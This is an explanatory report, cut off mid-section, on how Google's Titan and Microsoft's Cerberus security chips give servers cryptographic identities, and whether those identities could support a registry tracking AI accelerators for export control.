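# Hardware roots of trust built by cloud operators, and their use in identifying AI chips

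## How a device proves its identity, and why operators wanted their own proof

A hardware root of trust is a small protected circuit or chip that holds a secret key, and whose measurements and signatures the rest of a computer relies on. Companies that design processors and accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) build these circuits into their products. Large cloud operators have added their own security chips: Google has Titan, Microsoft has Cerberus and Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Nitro. Each operator also signs the identities of its own chips, so one server can carry identities from several companies, none of which has to recognise the others' signatures.

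Cloud operators built hardware roots of trust to keep tampered software out of their servers, but these systems now also matter for export control. A government that wants to track AI chips needs a chip registry that records who holds each accelerator and where it is. To keep that registry, it needs a reliable way to tell one accelerator from another. Operator identities might help with this, or they might split the registry among authorities that do not recognise each other. The outcome depends largely on what each identity refers to, who signs it and who outside the company can check it.

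### An example server

An example server has eight accelerators, A1 to A8, from one chipmaker. A host processor from a second chipmaker runs the operating system, and a security chip designed by the operator sits on the motherboard. Each of these ten parts holds its own secret key.

A single product, such as a server, often contains many independent computing devices from different suppliers, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a guide from the industry body that standardises security hardware. Disk controllers, management controllers and graphics accelerators can each have a separate root of trust and separate infrastructure for checking it.

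### Keys, certificates and random challenges

A serial number in flash memory is weak evidence of identity, because anyone who can read it can copy it into another device. Cryptographic identity instead uses a key pair, with a private key that stays inside the device and a public key that anyone may have. The device signs a message with its private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key.

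Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the device at the other end of a connection is A3. The auditor's software generates a large random number n, called a nonce, and sends it. A3 returns s = Sign(private key, n), and the software computes Verify(public key, n, s). If the check succeeds, something at the other end holds A3's private key. An impostor who recorded A3's earlier answers cannot reuse them, because they sign different numbers.

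The auditor still has to learn which public key belongs to A3, and can do so from a certificate. A device identity certificate commonly contains the model name, serial number and public key, and is signed by a certificate authority, usually the manufacturer's. The Trusted Computing Group compares it to the serial number plate on a piece of equipment. Manufacturers usually use their most valuable key, the root key, to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, then use the intermediate key to sign the device certificates. This forms a certificate chain, which the auditor checks link by link from A3 up to the root. The root certificate is normally signed only with its own key, so the auditor must get it from a source they already trust.

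In the example server the signatures run as follows.

| Private key | Where the key sits | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator maker's root key | With the accelerator maker | The maker's intermediate certificates |
| Accelerator maker's intermediate key | With the accelerator maker | One device certificate for each of A1 to A8 |
| Eight device keys, one per accelerator | Inside A1 to A8 | That accelerator's answers to challenges |
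| Processor maker's keys | With the processor maker | The host processor's device certificate |
| Processor's device key | Inside the host processor | The processor's answers |
| Operator's certificate authority key | With the operator | The security chip's certificate |
| Security chip's device key | Inside the chip on the motherboard | The chip's answers, and its measurements of boot firmware |

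The certificates for A1 to A8 and for the host processor are vendor certificates, since each one chains to the root key of its device's maker. The security chip's certificate gives the server a board identity. No signature in the table connects the board identity to the accelerators. If a technician replaces A3 with another accelerator of the same model, the security chip still has the same key and certificate and answers every challenge correctly. The board identity alone contains no information about which accelerators are in the server or how many there are.

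Someone has to make that connection separately. One standard way is a platform certificate, where a manufacturer can list a machine's components, including plug-in cards. Companies that later alter the machine can add signed supplements. The list describes the server as it was assembled, so a verifier who wants to detect a later swap must challenge A1 to A8 directly and compare their responses with the list.

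Certificates can also go bad before they expire, for instance when a private key leaks. A fresh nonce is no defence here, because a thief with A3's key can sign any number the auditor sends. The remedy is revocation: the issuer publishes a notice, commonly a signed list of certificate serial numbers, that withdraws the certificate. Revocation follows the lines of issue. The accelerator maker can revoke A3's vendor certificate and the operator cannot, although the operator is free to shut A3 out of its own network. An auditor therefore needs current revocation data from every authority whose certificates the server presents. (Google also uses the word for something else, the withdrawal of permission for an old firmware version to run.)

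### Attestation, DICE and SPDM

In attestation, a device signs a statement of its identity together with measurements of its firmware or software, so that a verifier can check what the device is running as well as which device it is. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the measured code changes. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values from the firmware's publisher. It also includes a nonce, a value used only once, in its request so that an old clean report cannot be passed off as current. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet standards body's general model of the process. It describes the aim as learning whether the other end of a communication is in an intended operating state.

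Each stage of start-up code measures the next stage before running it, but nothing runs before the first stage to measure it. The chain of measurements therefore starts with the hardware root of trust, which everyone who relies on the attestation has to take on trust.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a Trusted Computing Group standard for deriving device keys from a chip secret and measurements of the firmware. At power-on, the engine combines a secret U, unique to the chip, with the measurement of the first firmware layer, F1, to produce C1 = H(U, H(F1)), where H is a hash function. A hardware latch then hides U. The first layer computes C2 = H(C1, H(F2)) for the next layer, F2, and erases C1. Each later layer does the same for the one above it. Each layer also derives its keys from its own C value and signs a certificate for the next layer. A device's keys therefore change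 if its firmware is altered, and they differ from those of any other chip, even one with identical firmware.

DMTF, an industry body for hardware management standards, publishes the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, which defines the messages a server uses to request certificates and signed measurements from its components. Each component stores its certificate chains in numbered slots. NVIDIA (2025), for example, documents that its network devices support SPDM requests for certificates, challenges and measurements. The protocol is now also an international standard, published as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

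In SPDM, the key pair that conveys hardware identity stays the same whatever firmware the device runs, while keys further down the certificate chain may change with an update. A registry that tracks chips would therefore have to record the hardware identity key. DMTF leaves how keys are generated and installed outside the specification, so SPDM can deliver a chain that ends at either a chipmaker's root or an operator's.

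### Why operators wanted their own proof

Google and Microsoft publicly described their chips in 2017 and explained their reasons for building them. Both began with firmware, the code that runs before the operating system. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how a Google server starts. A small supervisory computer called the baseboard management controller first lets the processor out of reset. The processor then loads its boot firmware from a flash chip, followed by the boot loader and the operating system. Malicious code in that flash chip runs before the operating system's defences and can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Savagaonkar and Porter cite increasing attacks on privileged software and growing research on rootkits, programs that give an intruder hidden control.

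An implant can reach a device without coming over the network. Microsoft's November 2017 announcement of Project Cerberus lists supply-chain attacks during manufacturing, assembly and transit among the threats to platform firmware, along with malicious insiders, malware that exploits software bugs, and compromised firmware files. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in 2024, describes similar routes, in which a compromised manufacturer pre-installs malicious firmware, someone intercepts the hardware in transit, or an insider loads the firmware. None of these documents reports an actual implant in an operator's fleet, so they are evidence of what the companies feared but not of how often it happened.

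Processor makers already sold protection against tampered boot code, such as Intel's Boot Guard. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, a Google white paper (McCune and Altherr, 2017), gives the fullest account of why this did not satisfy an operator. Part of the objection is that Boot Guard and its equivalents are tied to one company's processor or chipset and don't cover the firmware of the management controller or the network card. In the example server, the host processor's maker could protect the processor's start-up code while the management controller booted from an altered flash chip. An operator that bought its next servers from a different processor maker would also have to redo much of the integration work.

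Operators also wanted control over the proof. Each maker's feature relies on a root of trust that the maker controls and that is hard to separate from the rest of the product. McCune and Altherr call these features opaque, so outsiders struggle to judge how much protection they give or how well they would recover from a flaw. Using the features also requires a business arrangement with the maker. An operator with no check of its own must accept whatever the maker's keys approve, including anything a thief or dishonest employee signs with them.

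By McCune and Altherr's account, Google kept the chipmakers' mechanisms and added its own root of trust. They found that a separate chip between the flash memory and the parts that boot from it could work alongside Boot Guard. An attacker would then have to defeat both, and an insider at only one of the two companies could not get past the other's check.

There is a good technical reason to keep a root of trust inside the processor or accelerator package as well as one outside it. Google Cloud acknowledges that an attacker can evade an external root of trust by tampering with the comparatively slow connection between the security chip and the flash memory. An internal one is harder to attack in this way, and Google's 2024 architecture uses one of each.

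Operators wanted to know that a server was theirs and had started with approved code. A board identity serves that purpose well, which helps explain why it provides so little information about the accelerators. The companies did not give an inventory of accelerators as a reason for wanting their own proof. Microsoft's first draft of Cerberus covered only motherboard firmware, and GPUs were on a list of components for later versions.

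### Three meanings of independence

When an operator's system is described as "independent of the chipmaker", the phrase can refer to the design of the security chip, the signature on its certificate or the record that gives the identity its meaning. A system can be independent in some of these respects but not others. Google's Titan, the subject of the next section, is independent in all three.

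When a company designs a chip, its engineers could leave a flaw or a backdoor in it. Savagaonkar and Porter say that Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chance of hardware backdoors. Another operator could buy a security chip from a supplier and still run its own certificate authority.

The issuer of a device's certificate determines whose root key a verifier needs to check it and who can revoke it. An operator can sign certificates for hardware it did not design. The standard for device certificates lets an owner install its own certificate beside the maker's. The Trusted Computing Group compares the owner's certificate to a company's asset tag. A3 could therefore carry both a vendor certificate and an owner certificate.

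The record kept on each chip is the easiest part of device identification to overlook. A certificate can establish that a key belongs to a chip with a certain serial number, but a separate database records when the company bought the chip, which motherboard it is on, and which building the motherboard is in. Google keeps such a registry for Titan and checks it before issuing a certificate. The registry lists the keying material and provenance of every chip. Without access to it, an outsider with Google's root certificate could confirm a signature but would learn little about the machine it came from.

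Suppose the operator of the example server logs each time A3 answers a challenge with its vendor key, and which motherboard the answer came from. The operator is the only party that knows where A3 is, although it designed no part of the chip and signed nothing for it. The accelerator maker, whose signature makes the identity credible, may have lost track of the chip when it left the warehouse.

### What tracking would require of an identity

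The tracking bills of 2025 and 2026 raise the possibility of a registry of AI chips. Such a registry would need each chip to have a unique, hard-to-copy identity that is tied to the accelerator and that outsiders can check. DMTF already strongly recommends that identity keys be unique to each device and come from strong random seeds, because the protocol's security depends on identities that nobody can easily modify, remove or copy.

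The vendor certificates of A1 to A8 can meet the first three requirements if the maker handled the keys properly. The board identity is also unique and hard to copy, but it belongs to the motherboard. A registry of board identities would count servers, and it could not track the eight accelerators if somebody moved them to another machine.

Both kinds of identity are hard to check from outside. An outsider needs the issuer's root certificate, up-to-date revocation data and a way to send the chip a nonce. The chipmaker or the operator can publish the first two, but the nonce must pass through the operator's network, which requires the operator's cooperation. Even a correct answer from A3 shows only that its key is somewhere behind that connection. The chip could be in the expected rack, or in another country with the operator's network relaying the challenge. To place A3 in a particular building,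 a registry needs separate evidence of location, and the most readily available source is the operator's records.

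## 2014 to 2017: Google's Titan chip and its private registry

Google designed its first Titan chips in 2014 and announced them in 2017. Scott Johnson, a Google hardware engineer, said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2018 that the company made them because it wanted to know that the equipment in its data centres was its own. The Next Platform's *Getting To The Root Of Security With Trusted Silicon* quotes his solution of tagging every device cryptographically and verifying the tag. McLellan's *Google's Titan* (2018) adds that a company with millions of servers cannot check them all by eye.

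The tag is a secret key inside Titan, a small microcontroller with its own processor, memory and random number generator. Titan draws about 15 milliwatts, according to *Hot Chips 2018* (Cutress, 2018), a live report of the talk. Google puts these chips in servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. *Building a Titan* (Modadugu and Richardson, 2018) describes a related chip, Titan M, which protects data on Pixel phones and is not used to identify servers.

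Most public information about the data-centre chip comes from Google. The company's accounts date from 2017 to 2025 and cover several generations of Titan, so the details sometimes differ.

### How a new chip gets its identity

New Titan chips pass through a secure room at a contractor's assembly and test plant. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, the room has four cameras and a door that should open only in an operational emergency. Nobody is inside while the equipment runs. Chips enter through an enclosure in one wall, and an automated handler presses each one onto a bed of nails, a set of pins that supply power and carry signals.

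Each handler contains another Titan chip, called a Scribe. A coat of epoxy with unique markings covers the Scribe, so that tampering would leave visible damage. The Scribe and the new chip then carry out these steps:

1. The Scribe releases the new chip from reset and sends it the provisioning firmware.
2. The new chip checks the firmware's signature with a public key in its mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the silicon. Firmware that Google has not signed fails this check.
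3. The firmware uses the new chip's random number generator to produce a secret, then burns it into fuses, which are permanent once blown. The secret never reaches the Scribe.
4. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and writes the public key into a record called a personalization manifest.
5. The chip authenticates the manifest with a class key, which is part of its circuit design.
6. The Scribe reads the manifest, signs it with a key unique to that Scribe, and the manifest goes to a registry database at Google.

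The class key and the Scribe's signature protect against different kinds of fraud. Every chip made from the same circuit design has the same class key, so it shows that a manifest came from a Titan but not which one. An attacker who extracted the class key from one chip could write manifests for chips that do not exist, but those manifests would lack the Scribe's signature. If someone put a counterfeit chip in the handler, the Scribe could sign its manifest, but the chip would lack the class key. An attacker at the plant therefore needs both keys to create a convincing false entry.

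To protect the signing key if a Scribe is stolen, Google keeps the key in the Scribe's volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. At every start-up, the Scribe fetches an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt it. Google sets this up offline with a k-of-n quorum, meaning that any k of n authorised people must take part. With k = 3 and n = 5, for instance, two dishonest employees could not register a Scribe on their own. Google also registers each signing key at an in-person ceremony.

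In their slides *Titan silicon root of trust for Google Cloud* (August 2018), Johnson and Rizzo describe the identity key as a hash of several partial secrets, each held in a different kind of circuit. McLellan lists the circuits as read-only memory, fuses, flash and logic. An attacker who could read the fuses under a microscope would still need the other parts. Dedicated hardware computes the key, and Titan's own processor cannot access it.

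The slides also show the hardware exporting an identity to the registry during manufacture and then permanently disabling export. They do not make clear whether early chips exported a public key or a secret that Google kept a copy of. The 2025 account specifies a public key. An outsider relying on the registry would need to know which one older chips exported, because anyone who copied a database of shared secrets could impersonate the chips in it, while copying public keys would not make this possible.

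Titan's fuses also record which of six life stages a chip has reached: raw, test, development, production, return for testing, or permanently disabled. A chip can only move forward through these stages, and a development chip can never become a production chip. Engineers can switch the test features of a faulty production chip back on, but the chip then permanently loses its production functions. This prevents an attacker from opening a working chip's test interface, altering the chip and putting it back into service.

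### The registry and the certification authority

A manifest in the registry links a key to a genuine Titan chip. A separate Titan certification authority, which Savagaonkar and Porter described in August 2017, issues the chip's identity certificates. To get one, the chip generates a certificate signing request, which contains a public key for the authority to certify. A quorum of Titan identity administrators directs the authority, which checks the request against the registry before issuing a certificate.

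Suppose the chip on the example server's motherboard is number 7041. Its request reaches the authority, the administrators find the manifest for 7041, and the keys match. Google treats the serial number as unique but not secret, so a counterfeit could copy it. But without the secret in 7041's fuses, the counterfeit could not produce a request that matches the manifest.

The authority is offline. Johnson and Rizzo's slides show an air gap, meaning no network connection, between it and the registry. An intruder in Google's network therefore cannot send the authority a request directly, and the quorum stops a single administrator from approving one. The authority also holds keys that protect the registry's contents.

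Titan's boot ROM mixes the identity of the firmware into the chip's keys, much as DICE later did. Savagaonkar and Porter say this lets Google fix a bug and then issue certificates that only patched chips can use. Google may replace such a certificate after an update, so the lasting link is between the secret in the chip's fuses and the manifest in Google's database.

By January 2025, Google's back-end systems were also looking up a Titan chip's public key in the registry's database of manifests when its server joined the production network. This check requires access to the database, whereas in an ordinary certificate system anyone with the root certificate can check a device without contacting the issuer. Google describes no outside access to the database.

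Google's registry of its Titan security chips is close to what a chip registry would need, but it does not cover the accelerators beside them. Google enrols each Titan chip before it leaves the test plant, and the entry contains a key that can later be challenged over a network. A government registry that began with accelerators already in use would have no such factory record, so it would have to rely on the chipmaker's certificates to show which keys were genuine.

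### Holding the processor in reset

Titan sits between a processor and the flash chip that stores the processor's boot firmware. All traffic between them passes through Titan over a connection called the Serial Peripheral Interface (SPI) bus. When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset so that it cannot run any instructions.

Titan first tests its own memory and verifies its own firmware. It stores two copies of the firmware so that Google can update one while the other runs. The chip tries the newer copy first, falls back to the older one if the signature is bad, and freezes if both fail. Once its own firmware is running, Titan reads the processor's boot firmware from the flash chip and checks its signature before releasing the processor.

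Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning that the company knows what code the processor ran from its first instruction. The processor can then measure later boot stages and send the results to Titan. Titan continues to monitor the SPI bus, and if it detects an unauthorised command to the flash chip, it replaces the command with a harmless one. The engineers had to do this with very little delay, because SPI gives a device in the middle no way to pause the sender.

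Titan can guard processors other than a server's main one, including AI chips. In its January 2025 account, Google Cloud says that Titan might be paired with a management controller or "an accelerator for workloads such as machine learning", but it does not name the accelerator or say how many boards have this arrangement. Google Cloud's *Titanium*, a product page as it stood in May 2024, links Titan to AI chips less directly. Titanium is Google's wider hardware system. It includes Titan chips and supports the company's A3 machines, which have GPUs, but those machines could have a Titan on the motherboard without having one for each GPU.

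Suppose accelerator A5 in the example server is on a removable card with its own Titan. If somebody moves the card to another server, the Titan moves with A5 and the motherboard stays behind. The Titan's identity would then be more useful to a registry than the motherboard's.

Even so, it would identify the card, not the accelerator. A skilled workshop could solder another accelerator of the same model in A5's place without changing the Titan's key or its firmware measurements. When someone at Hot Chips asked about using Titan on network cards, the speaker replied that once the chip is on a device, it is linked to that device. Cutress does not record whether the speaker meant a physical link or an entry in a database.

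Identifying the accelerator itself requires a key inside its package. In its September 2024 architecture paper, Google Cloud gives this role to Caliptra, a root of trust that goes inside processors, GPUs and Google's TPUs. Google also began compiling signed lists of the devices in each machine, and these lists can link several such identities.

It is also unclear from the public record how much of Google's fleet has Titan chips. DatacenterDynamics reported that Titan was on every motherboard in Google's data centres. Google has been more cautious in places, referring to production machines "equipped with Titan". A regulator counting Google's servers by their Titan chips would first need to find out how many servers had none.

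### Sealed credentials and version-bound keys

Boot firmware with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because Google may have signed it before anyone found a flaw in it. Google therefore makes a server's network access depend on running the right firmware versions. Google Cloud explains the method in a paper on boot integrity, last updated in May 2024.

Each server has a machine credential, which consists of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Servers check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a server without a working credential is useless in the fleet. Google seals the credential, which means encrypting it and tying it to a policy that lists the software the server must have booted. Titan makes the credential available only if the measurements from that boot satisfy the policy.

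Suppose Google wants to replace a server's kernel A, the core of its operating system, with a patched kernel B. Google's management system notifies the credential system that the server should run B. The credential system requests a sealing key from the server's Titan chip, which will use the key only after the server boots B. The credential system checks that the key's policy specifies B, then issues a new machine credential and encrypts it with the sealing key. The server stores the encrypted credential on its disk. Google revokes the old credential, so a server still running A is shut out until it is repaired.

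A server can use its credential only if it has booted approved software, so other servers do not have to examine its measurements. Google calls this implicit attestation.

Titan's firmware can also have flaws, and a flawed Titan might unseal credentials that it should not, so Google gives each firmware version its own key. For example, firmware version 3 can access the keys for versions 1, 2 and 3, but not version 4.

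| Titan firmware version | Keys it can reach | Can it open a credential sealed to version 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 | No |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | No |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes |

A hash chain would give this result, though Google does not publish its formula. Let K4 be the key for version 4, and let K3 = H(K4), K2 = H(K3) and K1 = H(K2), where H is a hash function. The hardware gives version 3 of the firmware K3 but not K4. The firmware can calculate K2 and K1 from K3, but it cannot calculate K4, because reversing a hash function is infeasible. In practice, the chain would start from a much higher version number to leave room for future versions.

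A Titan needs access to older keys because, after an update from version 3 to version 4, it still has to open data that it sealed under version 3. If researchers then find a serious flaw in version 3, Google can issue new credentials sealed to version 4. An attacker who reinstalls version 3 recovers the old keys, but those keys cannot open the new credentials.

Titan hardware can also prove to the production network which security version of its firmware is running. Google contributed to similar features in the specification for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the standard security chips found in many PCs and servers, so other manufacturers can offer the same protection.

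Sealing gives Google strong control over which servers can join its network, but it gives a government much less control over where accelerators go. If thieves took the example server, its motherboard would be useless in Google's fleet once Google revoked the credential. The server's accelerators, A1 to A8, could still work in somebody else's server because they don't need the credential to run.

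### The contractors' role

Titan's independence from chipmakers does not extend to outside suppliers, whose role is largest in the design and manufacture of the chip.

Johnson said Google wanted to own as much of the chip as it could, but he told the Hot Chips audience that it could not open-source some parts, including the flash, ROM and fuses, without input from component vendors. Several of these parts hold the partial secrets behind the identity key. A factory could also still alter the circuit during manufacture, even though Google designed the logic in-house.

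The assembly and test contractor handles every chip, but Google's process gives it little control over their identities. The contractor does not know the secrets in the fuses, cannot load its own provisioning firmware and cannot sign a manifest without a working Scribe. It could still lose or steal finished chips. A stolen chip would be a genuine Titan with a genuine manifest, so cryptography alone would not identify it as stolen. Google would need its own records to show that the chip should not be in use. According to Google's May 2024 paper, unique keys let the company trust only the Titan chips it expects to find in its data centres.

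This description of the protections comes from Google. The company says the secure room meets ISO and Common Criteria standards, which cover security management and product evaluation, but the 2025 account does not name a certificate or an auditor. Anyone outside Google would want to see that evidence before relying on Titan identities.

Google runs the authority that certifies Titan identities. It also signs Titan's firmware, using a key held in an offline security module under quorum control. No chipmaker is involved in these signatures.

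The registry also belongs to Google alone. Titan can make some of the company's other records harder to falsify. It pairs each entry in an audit log with the next value of a counter that only goes up, then signs the two together. An inspector who found entries 41, 42 and 44 would know that entry 43 was missing. According to Savagaonkar and Porter, even an insider with full control of the server cannot change or delete entries without detection. The feature does less to protect an inspector from Google itself, which writes Titan's firmware and decides what goes into the log.

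### What an outsider can check

Google's 2017, 2024 and 2025 papers on Titan do not include a root certificate for the Titan certification authority or describe any way for a customer to send a nonce to the Titan chip in a server. An outsider therefore cannot use those papers to check a Titan chip's identity.

Google does give customers a certificate with a similar-sounding purpose. A Shielded VM, a virtual machine with extra protection for its boot process, includes a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a TPM chip. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, as it stood in June 2026, says that a host can request a certificate for this virtual TPM from Google's certificate authority. Google Cloud's *Class GceShieldedIdentity (0.5.0)*, an undated software reference, describes a chain of certificates from the virtual TPM's attestation key to a trusted root.

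That certificate identifies a virtual machine (VM), not the hardware underneath. Google issues the keys to one VM's virtual TPM, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, a programmers' reference updated for 2026. A customer with permission can request them by project, zone and VM name. The certificate field can be empty, in which case the customer gets only a public key. Two VMs on one server would have two identities. Google can move some VMs to a different server while they run, so a VM's name does not reliably identify one physical machine.

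When Google launched Shielded VM, it said that it could chain its hardware root of trust up to the virtual TPM, according to SecurityWeek. That may well be true inside Google, but customers receive only the virtual TPM and have to trust Google that it is connected to a physical server.

The certificates that do identify physical hardware come mostly from chipmakers:

| Certificate available to customers | Issuer | What it identifies |
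|---|---|---|
| Virtual TPM attestation key certificate | Google | One VM's virtual TPM |
| AMD SEV-SNP certificate | AMD | A physical AMD processor |
| Intel TDX certificate | Intel | A physical Intel processor |

SEV-SNP and TDX are processor features that isolate a customer's VM from the cloud operator's software. Google's June 2026 overview describes both as hardware outside the service provider's control, and says that only their certificates contain evidence of a specific physical processor. Google fetches the certificates from AMD and Intel and keeps copies for its customers, but does not sign them.

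GPUs follow the same pattern. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a 2026 customer guide, explains how to send a nonce to an NVIDIA GPU and check the evidence it returns. The process checks the GPU's firmware and depends on an official NVIDIA driver. The guide does not mention Titan. A customer who wants to know which accelerator is running a job on Google Cloud therefore has to start from the chipmaker's identity rather than Google's.

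*Proof of Cloud* (2025) is an attempt to use both kinds of signature. It sets up two parallel roots of trust on Google Cloud, one from Intel TDX and the other from the cloud provider through a physical or virtual TPM. The design assumes that the provider issues the TPM's certificate. If the TPM is a physical chip, this certificate could identify a particular server but would not identify its accelerators.

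DigiCert (2026), an outside certificate authority, announced in June that it would act as a neutral root of trust for confidential workloads on Google Cloud, after working with Google for a year. If the service works as DigiCert claims, customers will no longer have to rely on Google's word alone. The company says it will attest to workloads and computing environments, which is different from keeping a list of chips.

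Google does publish its own root for physical devices in one product, Cloud HSM. The service uses hardware security modules, specialised devices for storing keys, made by Marvell. PKI Consortium's *GCP CloudHSM* explains that the modules' attestations lead back to Marvell's root certificate. Google Cloud's *Verificare una catena di certificati*, the undated Italian edition of a customer guide, also gives the address of an "owner root" in Google's name. Customers can download the certificate chains for their own keys and check them with a script from Google.

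This root shows that Google can sign as the owner of a device another company made, keep the maker's signature alongside its own, and let customers check both. It does not help to track AI hardware, because the modules are neither Titan chips nor accelerators.

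## 2017 to 2023: Microsoft's Cerberus and its published design

Microsoft announced Project Cerberus at a London conference on 8 November 2017, a few months after Google described Titan. Like Titan, Cerberus is a microcontroller that sits between a processor and its boot flash and guards the firmware. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* identified Titan's proprietary design as the main difference at the time. Microsoft gave its draft specification to the Open Compute Project (OCP), a body that Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded in 2011 to share data-centre hardware designs.

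Microsoft had already tried this approach with Project Olympus, a server design it gave to OCP half-finished. By November 2017 the finished servers were running in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and two manufacturers were selling them. Microsoft expected that opening Cerberus would likewise bring in other companies and improve security. It also wanted hardware vendors to build Cerberus into their products, and wrote the specification to suit any processor or peripheral. This may have been the stronger reason to publish, because a server contains parts from many suppliers, and Cerberus can challenge a network card only if the card's maker has built in a way to respond.

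The announcement described Cerberus as compliant with NIST 800-193, the US standards agency's guidelines for protecting firmware and recovering from attacks on it. The guidelines were still a draft, and Microsoft was among the companies commenting on them. The claim is therefore better evidence of what Microsoft intended than of how well the chip worked.

### How the platform's chip checks the other components

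Two Microsoft firmware engineers, Weimer and Hamdy (2021), describe the checks in detail in *Project Cerberus*, a draft attestation specification they began in 2018. In their design, one platform root of trust checks every component in the server. Each component also has its own root of trust, which can be a separate chip on the component's flash connection or a circuit inside the same package as the component's processor.

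Suppose the security chip on the example server's motherboard is a Cerberus chip, and accelerator A3 supports the protocol. The check would run as follows:

1. The Cerberus chip asks A3 for a hash of each certificate in its chain.
2. It requests the certificates themselves, skipping any that it has already checked and saved.
3. It looks up whether it trusts the root at the top of the chain.
4. It verifies every signature from the root down to A3's attestation key. If one fails, the check stops and A3 remains untrusted.
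5. It sends A3 a nonce, and A3 returns a signed measurement of its firmware.
6. It compares the measurement with a Component Firmware Manifest, a signed file that describes what the components should be running.

A3 keeps its measurements in registers. The protocol allows five of these, PMR0 to PMR4, but only PMR0 is compulsory. It has to cover all the changeable firmware that A3 loaded, the keys that approved the firmware, and the counters that prevent a return to older versions. A device cannot simply overwrite a register. It adds each new item D with the formula

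PMR_new = H(PMR_old || D),

where H is a hash function and || means that one value follows the other. If A3 loads firmware layers with measurements D1 and D2, the register goes from R to H(R || D1), and then to H(H(R || D1) || D2). Malicious code in the second layer cannot undo the record of its own loading, because it would have to find an input that hashes to the value it wants.

The platform's Cerberus chip uses PMR1 and PMR2 to record the manifests it applied and the results of its checks on components. A verifier elsewhere in the data centre can then query this one chip instead of contacting every component. But each register holds only a hash, so an auditor tracking accelerators cannot tell from PMR1 that A3 answered, or that there were eight accelerators rather than six. Cerberus devices can keep a log of the individual measurements behind each register, but the log is optional.

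A check can also succeed after an accelerator has been replaced. If a technician swapped A3 for another accelerator of the same model, the replacement would pass a check against a manifest that listed only trusted roots and approved firmware.

Cerberus has a counterpart to Google's sealed credentials. A remote verifier can encrypt a secret that the server needs, so that the server can read it only while a particular Cerberus chip has the right measurements. The verifier starts with a seed that only this chip can recover, and derives an encryption key and a signing key from it. It encrypts the secret to produce a ciphertext c. It then writes a policy P, which lists the required value of each register, and computes a tag:

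t = HMAC(signing key, c || P),

where HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key. The chip derives the same two keys from the seed and checks t. It gives the server the encryption key only if its registers match P. An attacker who edited P to suit tampered firmware would not have the signing key needed to compute a matching t.

The chip doesn't record who makes these requests or how often, so anyone who replays the package gets the same encryption key again. Weimer and Hamdy therefore restrict both the key and the secret to a single use. The verifier also needs the exact register values in advance, because a policy cannot accept a range.

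### Certificates and admission to Azure

According to Microsoft, every Cerberus chip has a unique identity with a certificate chain that leads to a Microsoft certificate authority. Weimer and Hamdy's draft uses DICE for the keys inside the chip, so the full chain looks like this:

| Key | Who or what certifies it | Effect of new firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's root key | Microsoft itself | None |
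| Chip's device identity key | Microsoft's certificate authority | Usually none, though some DICE designs replace it when the first firmware layer changes |
| Chip's attestation key | The device identity key | A new key if the measured firmware changes |

The draft leaves some of these details to each device's designers, including which key signs which type of answer.

A separate file, the Platform Firmware Manifest, lists the firmware versions that a server may run. The manifest is signed, and its version number can only go up, so an attacker cannot bring back an old manifest that still permits flawed firmware.

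Cerberus checks the server's firmware against this manifest and gives a measurement to Azure's Host Attestation Service. The service validates the measurement and decides whether the server may join the Azure fleet and run customers' work. If someone altered the flash chip of the example server's management controller, the measurement would no longer match and the service would keep the server out.

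The service decides whether to admit a host, but Microsoft's description of it does not mention a record of the accelerators in each host. The description also does not give customers the root certificate or a way to challenge a Cerberus chip. Microsoft may well hold accelerator records internally, as Google holds records of its Titan chips, but an outsider would have to ask for them.

A data-centre server usually proves its state to the wider network through a TPM on the motherboard, according to the Open Compute Project's *OCP Security announces version 1.0 specs for root of trust*. TPM makers commonly certify their own chips, so one motherboard could have two identities, one signed by Microsoft and the other by the TPM's maker.

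### Whether another company can run Cerberus under its own authority

The published design allows another company to do this, because none of the checks requires a Microsoft root. Weimer and Hamdy specify that whoever makes the request decides which roots to trust, and a Cerberus chip reads that decision from its manifest. A device can hold up to eight certificate chains but needs only one.

Microsoft also released the firmware's source code and tools in 2020, which Vaid announced in *Accelerating open source and hardware innovation to meet data and security demands*. According to the introductory file published with the code (Project Cerberus, 2020), most of the code does not depend on a particular chip. A company would still have to adapt it to its own hardware, and the supplied Linux version is only for development and testing. The company would then need a factory process for putting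 secrets into chips and a certificate authority to sign their identities.

It is less clear who makes Microsoft's own chips. Vaid, who ran Azure's hardware infrastructure, listed Intel, AMD, Broadcom, Nuvoton, Mellanox and NXP as partners and expected products supporting Cerberus in 2020. He did not say which of them, if any, made the chips in Azure. Microsoft's 2017 announcement and its Azure documentation do not name a manufacturer either. Anyone who wants to rely on Cerberus identities would need an inspector to see how the secrets got into the chips, and the inspector could not tell from these documents which factory to visit.

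If a second operator built its own Cerberus chips and signed their certificates, those chips could exchange messages with Microsoft's, but Microsoft's chips would reject the certificates until Microsoft added the second operator's root to a manifest. Publishing the design saves other companies engineering work but does not make them accept each other's signatures, and it could increase the number of authorities that a chip registry has to deal with.

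### Accelerator boards and newer chips

Microsoft's public statements from 2017, 2020 and 2022 show roots of trust getting closer to the accelerators, but none identifies an accelerator board that carries a Cerberus chip.

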